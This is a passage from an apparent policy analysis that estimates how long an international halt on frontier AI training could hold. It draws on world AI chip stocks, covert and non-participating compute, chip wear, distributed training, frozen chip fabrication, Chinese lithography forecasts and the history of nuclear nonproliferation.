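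The formula cannot represent this risk because it treats progress as smooth, so a yearly probability describes it better. If the chance of such a discovery were 1 percent a year, a 20-year halt would have an 18 percent chance of ending this way. At 3 percent a year the chance would be 46 percent, and at 5 percent, 64 percent. These rates are only illustrations, as nobody has a sound way to estimate the real one. The real rate would probably be higher if AI systems were free to search for new methods, since they could test many small-scale ideas on existing chips.

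## How many chips stay outside the halt and how long they last

The compute available outside a halt (*C* in the formula) is easier to estimate than the danger threshold, because chip companies report their sales and large data centres are visible. But nobody can directly count the chips that governments would miss.

### The world's stock of AI chips

At the end of 2025, the world had AI chips equal to about 20 million H100s. This total is inferred from Google's holdings, which were equal to about 5 million H100s, or roughly a quarter of the world's stock, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock had tripled in a year. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, puts the latest growth in computing capacity at 2.6-fold a year. At that rate, the stock would be equal to about 52 million H100s by the end of 2026.

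Sales figures give nearly the same number. The stock tripled to 20 million during 2025, so it must have gained about 13 million that year. Epoch AI finds that quarterly additions have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, chipmakers would add about 33 million in 2026.

Most of these chips are in the United States, which has received 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. China has received about 10 percent, and all other countries together about 18 percent. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026) puts the American compute advantage over China at nine to one. Chinese companies own just over 5 percent of the world's compute, not counting smuggled chips or compute they rent abroad.

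Epoch AI's *AI data centers* uses satellite images and building permits to track 86 sites, which hold an estimated 44 percent of global AI compute. Governments could start monitoring those sites quickly. They would need sales records and inspections to find the rest, which the database does not yet cover.

Public data are much too rough to reveal a small hidden stock. Most uncertainty ranges in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* span a factor of about two. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Changelog* recorded a correction to the ownership data that removed about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5 percent of the total. The count also covers only five chip designers and leaves out gaming cards, which matter more as algorithms improve.

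### Why the number of missing chips matters more than the share

Barnett points out that a halt can fail even if governments track a large share of the world's chips, because a violator needs only enough chips for a large training run. At 40 percent utilisation, about 80,000 H100s can perform 10^27 FLOP, the danger threshold assumed in the earlier examples, in a year. As the world's stock grows, those 80,000 chips become a smaller share of it, so inspectors have to be more thorough.

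The table shows this effect. The last two rows assume that the stock keeps growing 2.6-fold a year.

| End of year | World stock (H100-equivalents) | 1 percent of the stock | What that 1 percent can perform in a year | Share of the stock needed for 10^27 FLOP in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 6.7 million | 67,000 | 8×10^26 FLOP | 1.2% |
| 2025 | 20 million | 200,000 | 2.5×10^27 FLOP | 0.4% |
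| 2026 | 52 million | 520,000 | 6.5×10^27 FLOP | 0.15% |
| 2027 | 135 million | 1.4 million | 1.7×10^28 FLOP | 0.06% |

If inspectors had missed 1 percent of the chips at the end of 2024, those chips would have been too few to complete a training run of 10^27 FLOP within a year. By the end of 2026, 1 percent of the chips is more than six times what such a run needs. Better algorithms also reduce the number of chips that a dangerous run requires. If algorithms improve 3× a year, delaying a halt from the end of 2026 to the end of 2027 cuts the share of chips that governments can safely miss nearly eightfold, to 0.02 percent.

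MIRI guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring, or 0.02 to 1 percent of the stock at the end of 2026. MIRI is therefore assuming that governments would find at least 99 percent of the chips.

Chip smuggling despite export controls gives some evidence of how many chips can evade governments. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents (90 percent interval 290,000 to 1.6 million) into China by the end of 2025, about 3 percent of the world's stock. Epoch AI combined one estimate based on indictments and news reports about missing chips with another based on the size of the Chinese black market. The known allegations add up to almost 300,000. The total depends heavily on the share of diverted chips that authorities and journalists had detected, which Epoch AI assumed was between 10 and 80 percent.

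The amount of compute smuggled each year tripled from about 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025, while the world's stock of compute also tripled. Smuggling would grow this way if a roughly constant share of chips escaped control as the industry grew, but stricter export rules also gave people more reason to smuggle.

A halt should leave fewer chips outside control than export controls do, because member states would have to declare all their large clusters and keep them constantly monitored. If China joined, it could search its own data centres for smuggled hardware, but it would still have to convince the United States that it had declared everything. Barnett expects this to be hardest at sensitive military sites, which governments may refuse to open even if they have nothing to hide. He also warns that governments expecting a halt might stockpile chips beforehand, so a long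 public negotiation could increase the number outside control.

### Compute in three cases

The chips outside a halt could belong to a small actor, a covert project or a state that refuses to join. The table bases its figures for the covert project and the smaller state on the projected stock at the end of 2026. The covert project has 0.25 percent of that stock, the same share as in Plan A's scenario.

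| Who has the chips | H100-equivalents | FLOP in a year | Time needed for 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| One exempt cluster | 16 | 2×10^23 | 5,000 years |
| Covert project with 0.25 percent of the stock | 130,000 | 1.6×10^27 | 7 months |
| Non-participating state with 1 percent of the stock | 520,000 | 6.5×10^27 | 8 weeks |
| China, with its legal chips at the end of 2025 | 1.2 million | 1.5×10^28 | 3.5 weeks |

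These figures assume that each owner puts every chip into a single training run at 40 percent utilisation, using 16-bit arithmetic. A state's chips are spread over several sites and busy with other work, so its real figure would be lower.

The number for China comes from Epoch AI's finding that the compute in alleged smuggling cases equals about a quarter of what China had bought legally or made itself. Scher and colleagues treat China as an essential member of any agreement because a halt without it would leave out enough compute for a dozen or more 10^27 FLOP runs a year.

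As in the earlier examples, only the exempt cluster has to wait for better algorithms. Other governments would have about seven months to find the covert project. A state that openly stays out wouldn't hide its chips, so they would be easy to find. Barnett thinks diplomatic or economic pressure, or the threat of force, might be enough to manage a few such states. If that fails, the halt gives no protection against them under the assumed threshold. But the threshold is uncertain, and if a dangerous run needed 10^29 FLOP, even China's legal chips would take almost seven years to complete one with today's algorithms.

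### How fast hidden chips wear out

A covert project would also lose computing power over time as its chips fail, and it could not replace them if governments tracked all new production. Barnett considers new chips much easier to track than those already sold.

How long chips last is disputed. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives a typical lifespan of three to six years for Nvidia's data-centre chips. But companies often retire chips that still work, because newer ones do more computing for the same electricity. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* reports that developers stop using a leading chip for frontier training a median of 3.9 years after its release, as better chips replace it. A covert project that couldn't get better chips would keep its old ones running until they broke.

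Chips may therefore physically fail more slowly than their usual lifespan suggests. The next table starts with 500,000 hidden chips and compares an assumed failure rate of 9 percent a year with average lifetimes of six and three years. For simplicity, it treats the chance of failure as constant over a chip's life.

| Assumption | Share lost per year | Left after 5 years | Left after 10 years | Left after 20 years |
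|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed failure rate | 9% | 312,000 | 195,000 | 76,000 |
| Average life of six years | 15% | 217,000 | 94,000 | 18,000 |
| Average life of three years | 28% | 94,000 | 18,000 | 600 |

If algorithms did not improve, the project would fall below the 80,000 chips it needs for a yearly run of 10^27 FLOP after 19 years at the 9 percent rate, after 11 years if chips lasted six years on average, and after five and a half years if they lasted three. Wear alone would therefore take years to stop a large covert project, which could finish its training run in the first few months.

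Algorithmic progress usually outweighs these losses by a wide margin. The table below shows the project's effective compute after ten years as a multiple of its starting level.

| Algorithmic progress per year | No failures | 9 percent fail each year | Average life of six years | Average life of three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1× | 2.6 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 1.3× (a quarter of the 3× pace) | 16 | 6 | 3 | 0.6 |
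| 3× | 59,000 | 23,000 | 11,000 | 2,100 |

If algorithmic progress is 3× a year and 9 percent of chips fail each year, a project will lose three-fifths of its chips in ten years but still be able to do 23,000 times as much as it could at the start. Chip failures cancel out algorithmic progress only if that progress is no faster than 1.1× a year, or 1.4× if chips last three years on average.

Restricting research therefore makes chip wear much more important. In the formula, a loss of 9 percent a year makes *h* equal to 0.91. A smaller covert project with 10,000 chips, for example, would have an eighth of the compute it needs.

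| Algorithmic progress per year | Holding time without failures | 9 percent fail each year | Average life of six years | Average life of three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 1.9 years | 2.1 years | 2.2 years | 2.7 years |
| 1.3× (a quarter of the 3× pace) | 7.6 years | 12 years | 19 years | The project never reaches the threshold |

Chip wear delays this project by months if research continues at 3× a year, but if restrictions slow research to a quarter of that pace, wear adds at least four years and might stop the project. Tracking new chips and restricting research therefore reinforce each other, and together they could hold back a project of this size for decades.

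A state with its own chip factories, by contrast, can replace the chips it loses. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* expects Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. If Nvidia supplies about 18 million of the H100-equivalents added this year, 4 percent of its output is around 700,000. China had 1.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, including smuggled ones, and would lose only about 170,000 of them at a 9 percent failure rate. Chinese factories could therefore cover the losses several times over.

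They would find this harder if other countries cut off supplies. Without foreign memory chips, Huawei's output could fall to around 1 percent of Nvidia's by 2028, partly because Nvidia's own output would grow. Most other countries make no advanced AI chips, so their stocks would run down under export controls, as MIRI expects.

### Training across separate clusters

The calculation for the small actor assumes that the actor can use only one exempt cluster. Developers are working on distributed training, in which clusters in different places train one model together. If that became practical for dangerous models, the compute available outside the halt would depend on how many exempt clusters an actor could combine, as well as on the 16-chip limit.

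If 1 percent of the world's chips at the end of 2026 were in exempt clusters of 16, there would be about 32,500 of these clusters. None could do a dangerous run alone, but together they could perform 6.5×10^27 FLOP a year. An actor that combined even a small fraction of them could do a dangerous run much sooner.

| Exempt clusters working together | H100-equivalents | Holding time at 3× | Holding time at a quarter of that pace |
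|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 7.8 years | 31 years |
| 10 | 160 | 5.7 years | 23 years |
| 100 | 1,600 | 3.6 years | 14 years |
| 1,000 | 16,000 | 1.5 years | 5.9 years |

These holding times are lower bounds, because they assume that separate clusters work together as efficiently as a single one. Data moves much more slowly between sites than within a data centre, so some computing power would go to waste. An operation with hundreds of sites would also involve more people and purchases, giving investigators more chances to notice it.

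Barnett suggests that governments might respond by capping the memory of unmonitored clusters, an idea from a 2026 proposal by Rahman. This would constrain training separately from the draft's limit on computing speed, because a cluster needs enough memory to hold the parts of the model it is training.

If a memory cap proved insufficient, governments could lower the 16-chip limit, but they would then have to find and monitor many more owners. Barnett also considers having intelligence agencies look for violators and asking internet providers to watch for suspicious data transfers, though the most competent violators might evade the providers' monitoring. Barnett rates advances in distributed training as difficult to reverse, so MIRI's proposed ban on such research would protect the limit best if it began before the methods were good enough for frontier models.

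## How much hardware improves if leading-edge chip production is frozen

Most of the holding times so far assume that an actor outside the halt never gets better chips, so *h* in the formula is 1. How realistic this assumption is depends on what governments do about the few factories (fabs) that make the most advanced chips. Chipmakers label each generation of manufacturing process in nanometres, with smaller numbers for finer transistors.

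### What governments could freeze

A freeze on leading-edge production could mean closing the advanced fabs, controlling who receives their chips, or stopping the move to finer processes.

| Kind of freeze | What still improves | What a small actor can get | Likely *h* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced fabs close | Nothing at the leading edge | Used chips and new chips from older processes | 1 or less |
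| Fabs supply only monitored sites | Chips inside the halt | Stolen or resold chips | 1 if tracking works |
| Fabs keep running but adopt no finer process | Chip designs, number formats and prices | New chips every year | About 1.3 at first, then falling towards 1 |

Closing the fabs gives the firmest guarantee but costs the most, because the same factories make chips for phones and laptops. Scher and colleagues would keep the fabs open under monitoring, and the restrictions they propose on chip design would also slow hardware improvement under the halt.

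Banning only finer manufacturing processes is the weakest option, because companies could still sell chips to the public and design better ones for the existing process.

Better hardware helps only an actor who ignores the MIRI draft's limit on unmonitored clusters. The relevant trend is performance per dollar if that actor is limited by money, but performance per watt matters more if its main worry is being detected through its electricity use.

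### Current trends in price and energy use

Epoch AI estimates that the average performance per dollar spent on AI chips has grown 49 percent a year since 2023, with a 90 percent interval of 36 to 66 percent. Older estimates were lower.

| Estimate | Performance per dollar | Performance per watt |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware*, machine-learning chips | 39% a year | 26% a year |
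| The same study, all graphics chips | 32% a year | 29% a year |
| Epoch AI, October 2024, leading AI chips | 30% a year | 40% a year |
| Epoch AI, chips sold from 2023 to 2025 | 49% a year | Not measured |

The 2024 figures come from *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year* (Rahman, 2024) and *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (Epoch AI, 2024).

The new price figure covers only three years of uneven progress. Performance per dollar rose 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. But the rate is the same over a longer period. Nvidia's GB300, which went on sale in 2025, delivers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as its P100 did in 2016, which works out to 1.49× a year.

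Epoch AI scores a chip by multiplying its operations per second by the number of bits in each number it operates on, so a chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long gets the same score. Developers who can train with shorter numbers gain more than 49 percent a year.

Electricity is a minor cost for a small actor. Sixteen H100s in two servers draw about 23 kilowatts at full load, which costs around $20,000 a year at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, while the chips cost about $500,000. Energy efficiency matters more to a covert project, because a hidden stock of 100,000 H100s would draw about 140 megawatts, enough to attract attention. Chips twice as efficient would need half the power for the same computation.

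### Nvidia's thousandfold gain

Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, has calculated where past improvements came from. *Heeding Huang's Law* (Merritt), an article on Nvidia's blog, reports that the company's chips became 1,000 times faster at running AI models in ten years, and that finer manufacturing processes accounted for only a factor of 2.5. *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024) extended the account to twelve years.

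| Source of improvement | Gain over ten years | Gain over twelve years |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | 16× | 32× |
| More complex instructions | 12.5× | 12.5× |
| Finer manufacturing processes | 2.5× | 3× |
| Sparsity (skipping some of a model's numbers) | 2× | 2× |
| More silicon in each chip | None | 2× |
| Product | 1,000× | 4,800× |

Arithmetic on shorter numbers uses less energy because it needs simpler circuits. *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023) gives the energy of a 32-bit integer multiplication as 3.1 picojoules and that of an 8-bit one as 0.2, a 16-fold difference.

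Chips use less energy per calculation when each instruction does more arithmetic. Fetching and decoding an instruction uses about 30 picojoules, regardless of how much arithmetic it performs. For a simple multiply-and-add, that is 20 times the energy of the arithmetic. Newer instructions multiply whole blocks of numbers at once, which cuts this overhead to between 16 and 22 percent of the energy of the arithmetic.

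The thousandfold figure overstates the gain for training. It compares 32-bit arithmetic on a 2012 chip, the K20X, with 8-bit arithmetic and sparsity on the H100. At 16 bits without sparsity, the H100 performs 989 trillion operations a second, about 250 times the K20X's 3.9 trillion at 32 bits.

The 2.5× figure for manufacturing also looks too low. Nvidia's 2017 V100, made on a 12-nanometre process, already had block instructions and performed 125 trillion 16-bit operations a second. The H100 is eight times as fast at the same precision, so the two largest items in Nvidia's list explain little of the difference. Some of the speedup comes from the H100's higher power use, but finer transistors also made room for more arithmetic units.

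Epoch AI finds that raw operations per second grew about 20 percent a year, or about sixfold in a decade, excluding gains from block instructions and shorter number formats. Some of that growth came from larger and more power-hungry chips as well as finer transistors. Rahman's *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* attributes the improvement to growing transistor counts, better manufacturing and designs specialised for AI. A freeze on finer processes would therefore slow progress more than Nvidia's breakdown suggests, though much of the past improvement did come from other sources.

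### What can still improve at a fixed process

Nvidia's Blackwell chips give a rough idea of how much hardware improves when the manufacturing process barely changes. Nvidia advertises the B200, a Blackwell chip, as five times as fast as the H100. By Dally's figures, a factor of two comes from using 4-bit numbers, another two from joining two pieces of silicon in one chip, and only 1.2 from the process. At the same 8-bit precision, the B200 is 2.5 times as fast as the H100, or 1.25 times as fast per piece of silicon. The slightly finer process explains nearly all of that 1.25.

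Performance per dollar still improved substantially. At 2025 prices, the GB200, a Blackwell product, offers 1.76 times as much as the H100, and the later GB300 offers 2.33 times as much. The GB200 is about 2.5 times as fast as the H100, which implies that Nvidia charges only about 40 percent more for twice the silicon.

Prices could fall further without any new technology. Nvidia's profit margins are high, and Google's TPU v6e delivers 5.9 times the H100's performance per dollar when priced at what Google pays to have it made. A small actor couldn't buy at that price today. But if a freeze left fabs making the same chips for years, competition could push prices towards production cost, perhaps increasing performance per dollar sixfold.

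There is less left to gain from shorter number formats. Blackwell chips already support 4-bit numbers, which can take only 16 values. Two more halvings would reach a single bit, so operations per second could at most quadruple if speed rose in proportion, and accuracy would probably suffer long before that. Rounding to a 4-bit integer can change a value by up to 33 percent. Spacing the 16 values logarithmically cuts the maximum error to 9 percent, so better formats may let developers use short numbers more widely.

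Complex instructions have also already produced their largest efficiency gain. Overhead is down to about a fifth of the arithmetic, so removing all of it would make chips at most 1.2 times as efficient. Sparsity could improve efficiency more, but so far it has mainly helped people run models that are already trained.

Moving data is now a bigger problem than arithmetic. Reading one word from memory outside the chip takes 640 picojoules, thousands of times the energy of an 8-bit multiplication. Engineers can move data more efficiently by stacking memory on processors and linking chips more closely, neither of which requires finer transistors in the processor. The B200's memory transfers data 2.4 times as fast as the H100's. A freeze meant to stop hardware progress would therefore have to cover memory and packaging plants as well as the fabs that make processors.

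Huawei is already trying to improve its AI chips without the finest manufacturing processes, which export controls keep out of its reach. It is betting on a design technique called LogicFolding, large clusters and memory made in-house, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). Its chips still trail Nvidia's best, but it has brought its schedule forward. AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026) reports that Huawei plans to launch one version of its Ascend 960 in the first quarter of 2027 and another in the third.

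Better software can speed up chips that an actor already owns. Dally's 2023 slides show Nvidia's A100 chips training some models up to 2.5 times as fast after two and a half years of software work. In the worked example, the small actor's chips run at 40 percent of peak speed, so even perfect software could make them at most 2.5 times as fast.

In 2024 Dally expected about another tenfold gain in efficiency from sparsity, number formats and more efficient data movement. He did not say how much of this gain would need finer transistors or how much would help training, so tenfold is a generous guess at the gain still available without a better manufacturing process. If efficiency improved 1.3× a year, chipmakers would reach that limit in under nine years.

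### Gaming cards, used chips and older fabs

If a freeze covered only data-centre chips, gaming cards would keep improving. A gaming card with a sixth of an H100's speed costs very roughly $2,000, so 96 of them would match the speed of 16 H100s for about $190,000, much less than the H100s cost. But the cards' small memories and slow connections make them harder to use together for a large training run. The investor Tunguz reports a study of AI models that run on local computers, in which better chips raised capability per watt 1.7× between 2023 and 2025, or 1.3× a year.

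Buying used chips would let a small actor keep improving its hardware, though it would lag behind the frontier. If monitored sites sold their chips after four years, each new generation would eventually reach the open market. Governments could prevent this by tracking chips until they are destroyed.

Older fabs outside the agreement could also make AI chips, though slower ones. Nvidia's A100, a 7-nanometre chip, has about a third of the H100's speed at 16 bits, so matching 16 H100s would take about 50 chips like the A100, or nearly 130 like the 12-nanometre V100. Once a fab has reached its best design, *h* stays close to 1. The fab would then mainly replace chips that wear out and increase *C*, the compute available outside the halt.

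Making large chips on an unfamiliar process is difficult. According to TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?*, N+3, the newest process at the Chinese chipmaker SMIC, works for phone chips but is likely to produce too many defects in data-centre chips, which are much larger. If defects fall at random and half of all phone chips have none, only 0.4 percent of chips eight times that size would be defect-free. Manufacturers can still use many of the others by switching off the faulty parts.

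### How long a new entrant needs

Lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon, are the hardest to replace. Immersion deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines can make 7-nanometre chips if a fab prints each layer in several steps. Finer processes generally need extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only ASML sells. Each EUV machine contains more than 100,000 components, and ASML relies on 5,100 suppliers.

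China has made the largest effort to replace them. AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, published in June 2026, uses ASML's history to estimate how long China needs. One method counts the years the global industry took from starting work on a technology to using it commercially, and adds them to the date China started. For EUV, the industry took 23 years, from 1997 to 2020. The other method finds the ASML machine that most resembles China's best prototype and counts how long ASML took from there.

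| Method | DUV machines making 7-nanometre chips at scale | EUV machines making 5-nanometre chips at scale |
|---|---|---|
| Time the industry needed | 2032–2038 | 2038–2044 |
| Time from a similar ASML machine | 2033–2036 | 2037–2039 |

The bank UBS reaches a similar conclusion on EUV. It places China about where ASML was in 2004, some 15 years before ASML mass-produced EUV machines, according to TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). At the same pace, China would mass-produce them in about 2041. UBS is more optimistic about DUV and expects high-volume production of the machines in two to five years, but large-scale production of 7-nanometre chips on them would come later.

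The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported in July that a state-backed company in Shanghai had started manufacturing immersion DUV machines. China plans to build about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, while ASML makes 130 a year (James 2026, *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*). Between 2021 and 2024, China imported about 180 DUV machines of all kinds, or 45 a year, which is more than twice the 2027 target.

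China's EUV prototype, finished in early 2025, fills nearly a whole factory floor and produces EUV light but has not made a working chip. In October 2026 the start-up Langdao Silex showed a separate light source with a claimed 90 percent of Chinese-made components. It delivers 15 watts, according to *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li 2026), and the company promises commercial use in three to five years. Experts interviewed in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo 2026) doubt that China will have a viable EUV machine within a decade. One said that China announced a less advanced lithography machine years ago and that he had not yet heard of any fab using it in mass production.

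A working light source or prototype can still be many years from commercial production. ASML had EUV machines that might count as pre-commercial from 2006, but fabs didn't begin commercial production with them until 2019. ASML spent much of that time making them reliable with help from chipmakers, and Chinese fabs have preferred ASML's machines whenever they could get them.

China could beat these dates, since it knows which approaches worked for ASML and can hire ASML's former staff, steal designs and spend heavily. Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis predicted in March 2026 that China would have fully domestic DUV machines and pre-commercial EUV machines by 2030. More capable AI might also speed up the engineering, though a halt would limit that help. But China's suppliers have less experience than ASML's, and one missing component can delay a whole machine. The forecast behind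 these dates is based on a single company's history, so its ranges may well be too narrow.

China also has a large head start over other possible entrants, because its fabs already make 7-nanometre chips on imported machines. If China joined the halt, a state outside it would probably need longer to build advanced fabs than China would. That fits Scher and colleagues' guess that rebuilding a dismantled chip industry might take a decade or more.

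For the next few years, a shortage of manufacturing capacity will limit China more than a lack of new designs. Huawei admits it cannot make enough chips to meet demand (Peddie 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*).

### Hardware in the worked example

The next table adds hardware growth to the example of a small actor with 16 H100s and a 5,000-fold gap. It assumes the actor ignores the cluster limit and always owns the best hardware the same budget can buy. In the first row, 9 percent of its chips fail each year and it can't replace them.

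| Yearly change in hardware | Holding time if algorithms improve 3× a year | At 10× a year | At a quarter of the 3× pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% loss | 8.5 years | 3.9 years | 47 years |
| None | 7.8 years | 3.7 years | 31 years |
| 1.1× | 7.1 years | 3.6 years | 23 years |
| 1.3× | 6.3 years | 3.3 years | 16 years |
| 1.49× | 5.7 years | 3.2 years | 13 years |

As in the first worked example, hardware matters most when research is slow. Hardware growth of 1.3× a year halves the holding time if research advances at a quarter of the 3× pace, but shortens it by less than five months if research advances at 10× a year.

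However, constant growth is a poor assumption over such long periods. Shortening the halt from 31 years to 16 would require hardware to become 64 times better per dollar, and Dally expects only a tenfold gain. The next table allows for limits and delays.

| How hardware improves | Holding time at 3× | At a quarter of that pace |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3× a year without limit | 6.3 years | 16 years |
| 1.3× a year up to a total of tenfold | 6.3 years | 23 years |
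| 1.3× a year up to a total of 60-fold | 6.3 years | 16 years |
| 1.3× a year, starting after four years (used chips) | 7.0 years | 18 years |
| 1.3× a year, starting after ten years (new fabs) | 7.8 years | 21 years |
| 1.3× a year, starting after 17 years (new fabs) | 7.8 years | 24 years |

The 60-fold row combines Dally's tenfold improvement with a sixfold fall in prices. Cheaper chips could therefore cancel much of the benefit of a ban on finer processes. The last two rows use the AI Futures Project's range of 2037 to 2044 for Chinese EUV production. They assume that the halt begins in 2027, that the new fabs' first chips only match the H100, and that the small actor can buy the successors to those chips. New fabs would come too late to matter at 3× a year, but they could shorten a halt that would otherwise last 31 years by seven to ten years.

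Consumer hardware would also become a problem sooner. If new gaming cards kept improving 1.3× a year, the best card on sale could carry out a dangerous run after 9.6 years at the 3× pace, instead of the 12 years calculated earlier for today's cards. At a quarter of the 3× pace, the time would fall from 48 years to 24.

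## How long nuclear and other technology controls have delayed acquisition

Governments have tried to stop dangerous technologies from spreading since the 1940s. Their record gives an estimate, independent of any model of AI progress, of how long a halt could hold. Nuclear weapons are the best-documented case.

### Ten nuclear states in 61 years

Encyclopedia of Military Science's *Proliferation, Nuclear* lists eight states that tested nuclear weapons between 1945 and 2006.

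| State | First test | Years after the first American test |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | 0 |
| Soviet Union | 1949 | 4 |
| United Kingdom | 1952 | 7 |
| France | 1960 | 15 |
| China | 1964 | 19 |
| India | 1974 | 29 |
| Pakistan | 1998 | 53 |
| North Korea | 2006 | 61 |

Two more states built weapons without an acknowledged test. Israel is widely believed to have had them since the 1960s. South Africa built a small arsenal in the 1980s and dismantled it in the 1990s. That leaves nine nuclear states today, the same count as in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025).

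In March 1963, President John F. Kennedy predicted that there might be 10 nuclear states by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975, according to *Following are some highlights from President Kennedy’s news conference this evening*, a summary from the same day. Counting Israel, there were six in 1970 and seven in 1975. These counts are not a full test of his forecast, because he was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests and describing a world without one. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a partial ban that August.

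### Why later programmes took longer

About 31 countries have at least explored a nuclear weapons programme, of which 17 launched one and ten acquired deliverable weapons (Bleek 2017, *When Did (and Didn’t) States Proliferate?*). The political scientist Jacques Hymans also counts 17 serious projects, and in *Botching the Bomb* (2012) he compares those that began before 1970 with those that began later.

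| Start of project | Projects | Successes | Average time to a bomb, successes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1970 | 7 | 7 | About 7 years |
| Since 1970 | 10 | 3 | About 17 years |

Six of the later projects failed, and Hymans left Iran's undecided. The difference between the earlier and later projects is probably not due to chance. If the starting date had no effect, the chance that all six failures would be among the nine later projects with known outcomes would be 1 percent.

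The 17-year average understates the difficulty because it leaves out the seven projects that never produced a bomb. If those seven lasted ten years each on average, the ten later projects would have spent a total of 121 years producing three bombs, or one for every 40 years of work. The early projects spent about 49 years producing seven, or one for about every seven years of work.

Hymans attributes only part of the slowdown to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, with its inspections and export controls, because governments did not enforce those controls seriously until the 1990s, at least 20 years after projects began to slow. He mostly blames bad management. The early projects generally let scientists run their own work, whereas later leaders relied on threats, rewards and political loyalty.

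His main example is Iraq, which spent about $1 billion over ten years without producing any weapons-grade uranium. In 1987 Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who controlled the programme, asked how soon the first centrifuge would run. The scientist in charge thought it would take two years but was afraid to say more than one. He was told to do it in 45 days, and the rotor cracked on its first test. Libya bought its equipment abroad, and inspectors later found much of it still in packing crates.

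A shortage of money does not explain these failures. Hymans notes in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation* that the states that failed were, on average, richer when they started than those that succeeded. China was poor and isolated, but under a general who put expertise above political reliability, it tested a bomb nine years after starting, three years ahead of schedule.

Controls may still have mattered more than Hymans allows. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, the nuclear engineer R. Scott Kemp says technical barriers can worsen a badly run programme's problems. A state that can't manage its own engineers also depends more on imports, which export controls can block.

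If Hymans is right, the slowdown in nuclear projects is little reason to expect a covert AI project to be slow. The United States and China are the states best placed to run one, and both already have companies that build frontier models. Their projects would resemble the early nuclear ones, which all succeeded in about seven years even though some had to invent much of the technology.

### How enrichment became cheap

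Producing the explosive material is the hardest step in building a nuclear bomb, according to *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008). One way to produce it is to enrich uranium, which means raising its share of the isotope uranium-235. Enrichment capacity plays much the same role in nuclear control as compute does in an AI halt, because both are scarce inputs that governments try to restrict.

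The wartime enrichment plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, employed some 12,000 people and used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. By the 1960s, a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a plant that enriched enough uranium for one bomb a year. The plant would fit in a school cafeteria and run on one diesel generator, and in 2014 it might have cost as little as $20 million. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan 2025) quotes this comparison from Kemp.

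The gas centrifuge, which spins uranium gas to separate its isotopes by weight, made this possible. American scientists gave up on centrifuges during the war because the machines kept breaking down. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian held prisoner in the Soviet Union, helped develop a much simpler design there and described it to American officials in 1957.

The US government paid Union Carbide to build centrifuges based on the Soviet design, to find out how easily other countries could do the same. A team of no more than 15 people learned to make every part and had a connected group of machines working within 15 months, according to the National Security Archive's *It would "Not be too Difficult" to Build a Secret Plant* (2012).

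In 1960 the company also estimated that a highly industrial country such as Sweden would need about five years to produce weapons material, and one with limited industry, such as Brazil, about 6.5. A non-industrial country would need about eight years, only about three more than the highly industrial one, but it would also need help from a more advanced country.

In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) uses the history of 20 countries to argue that nearly every state can now build a basic centrifuge without foreign help or restricted materials. He told MIT News that the technical barrier slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s.

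The United States had been trying to limit the spread of centrifuge technology since at least 1954. Documents from the National Security Archive show that American occupation authorities in West Germany blocked a sale of centrifuges to Brazil. Brazil had still bought some by 1960. Copies of Zippe's report on a simpler centrifuge design also circulated openly, and the head of Iraq's centrifuge team later said he had obtained one.

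The barrier therefore lasted between 16 and 35 years after the first known refusal. This is the closest historical parallel to how long a halt could hold against small actors, though the delay reflects the difficulty of the engineering as well as the effect of the controls.

*Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation* says instead that Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and North Korea couldn't make centrifuges themselves and turned to foreign suppliers. Both accounts could be largely right if the states that most wanted a bomb were often among the least able to build one. In that case, controls delayed those states, even though many others could have ignored the controls.

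### The Khan network

Pakistan's A. Q. Khan stole centrifuge designs from the European company Urenco in the mid-1970s, and his network later supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea. Montgomery argues in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* that this leak slowed proliferation, even though it appears to be a clear case of technology controls failing.

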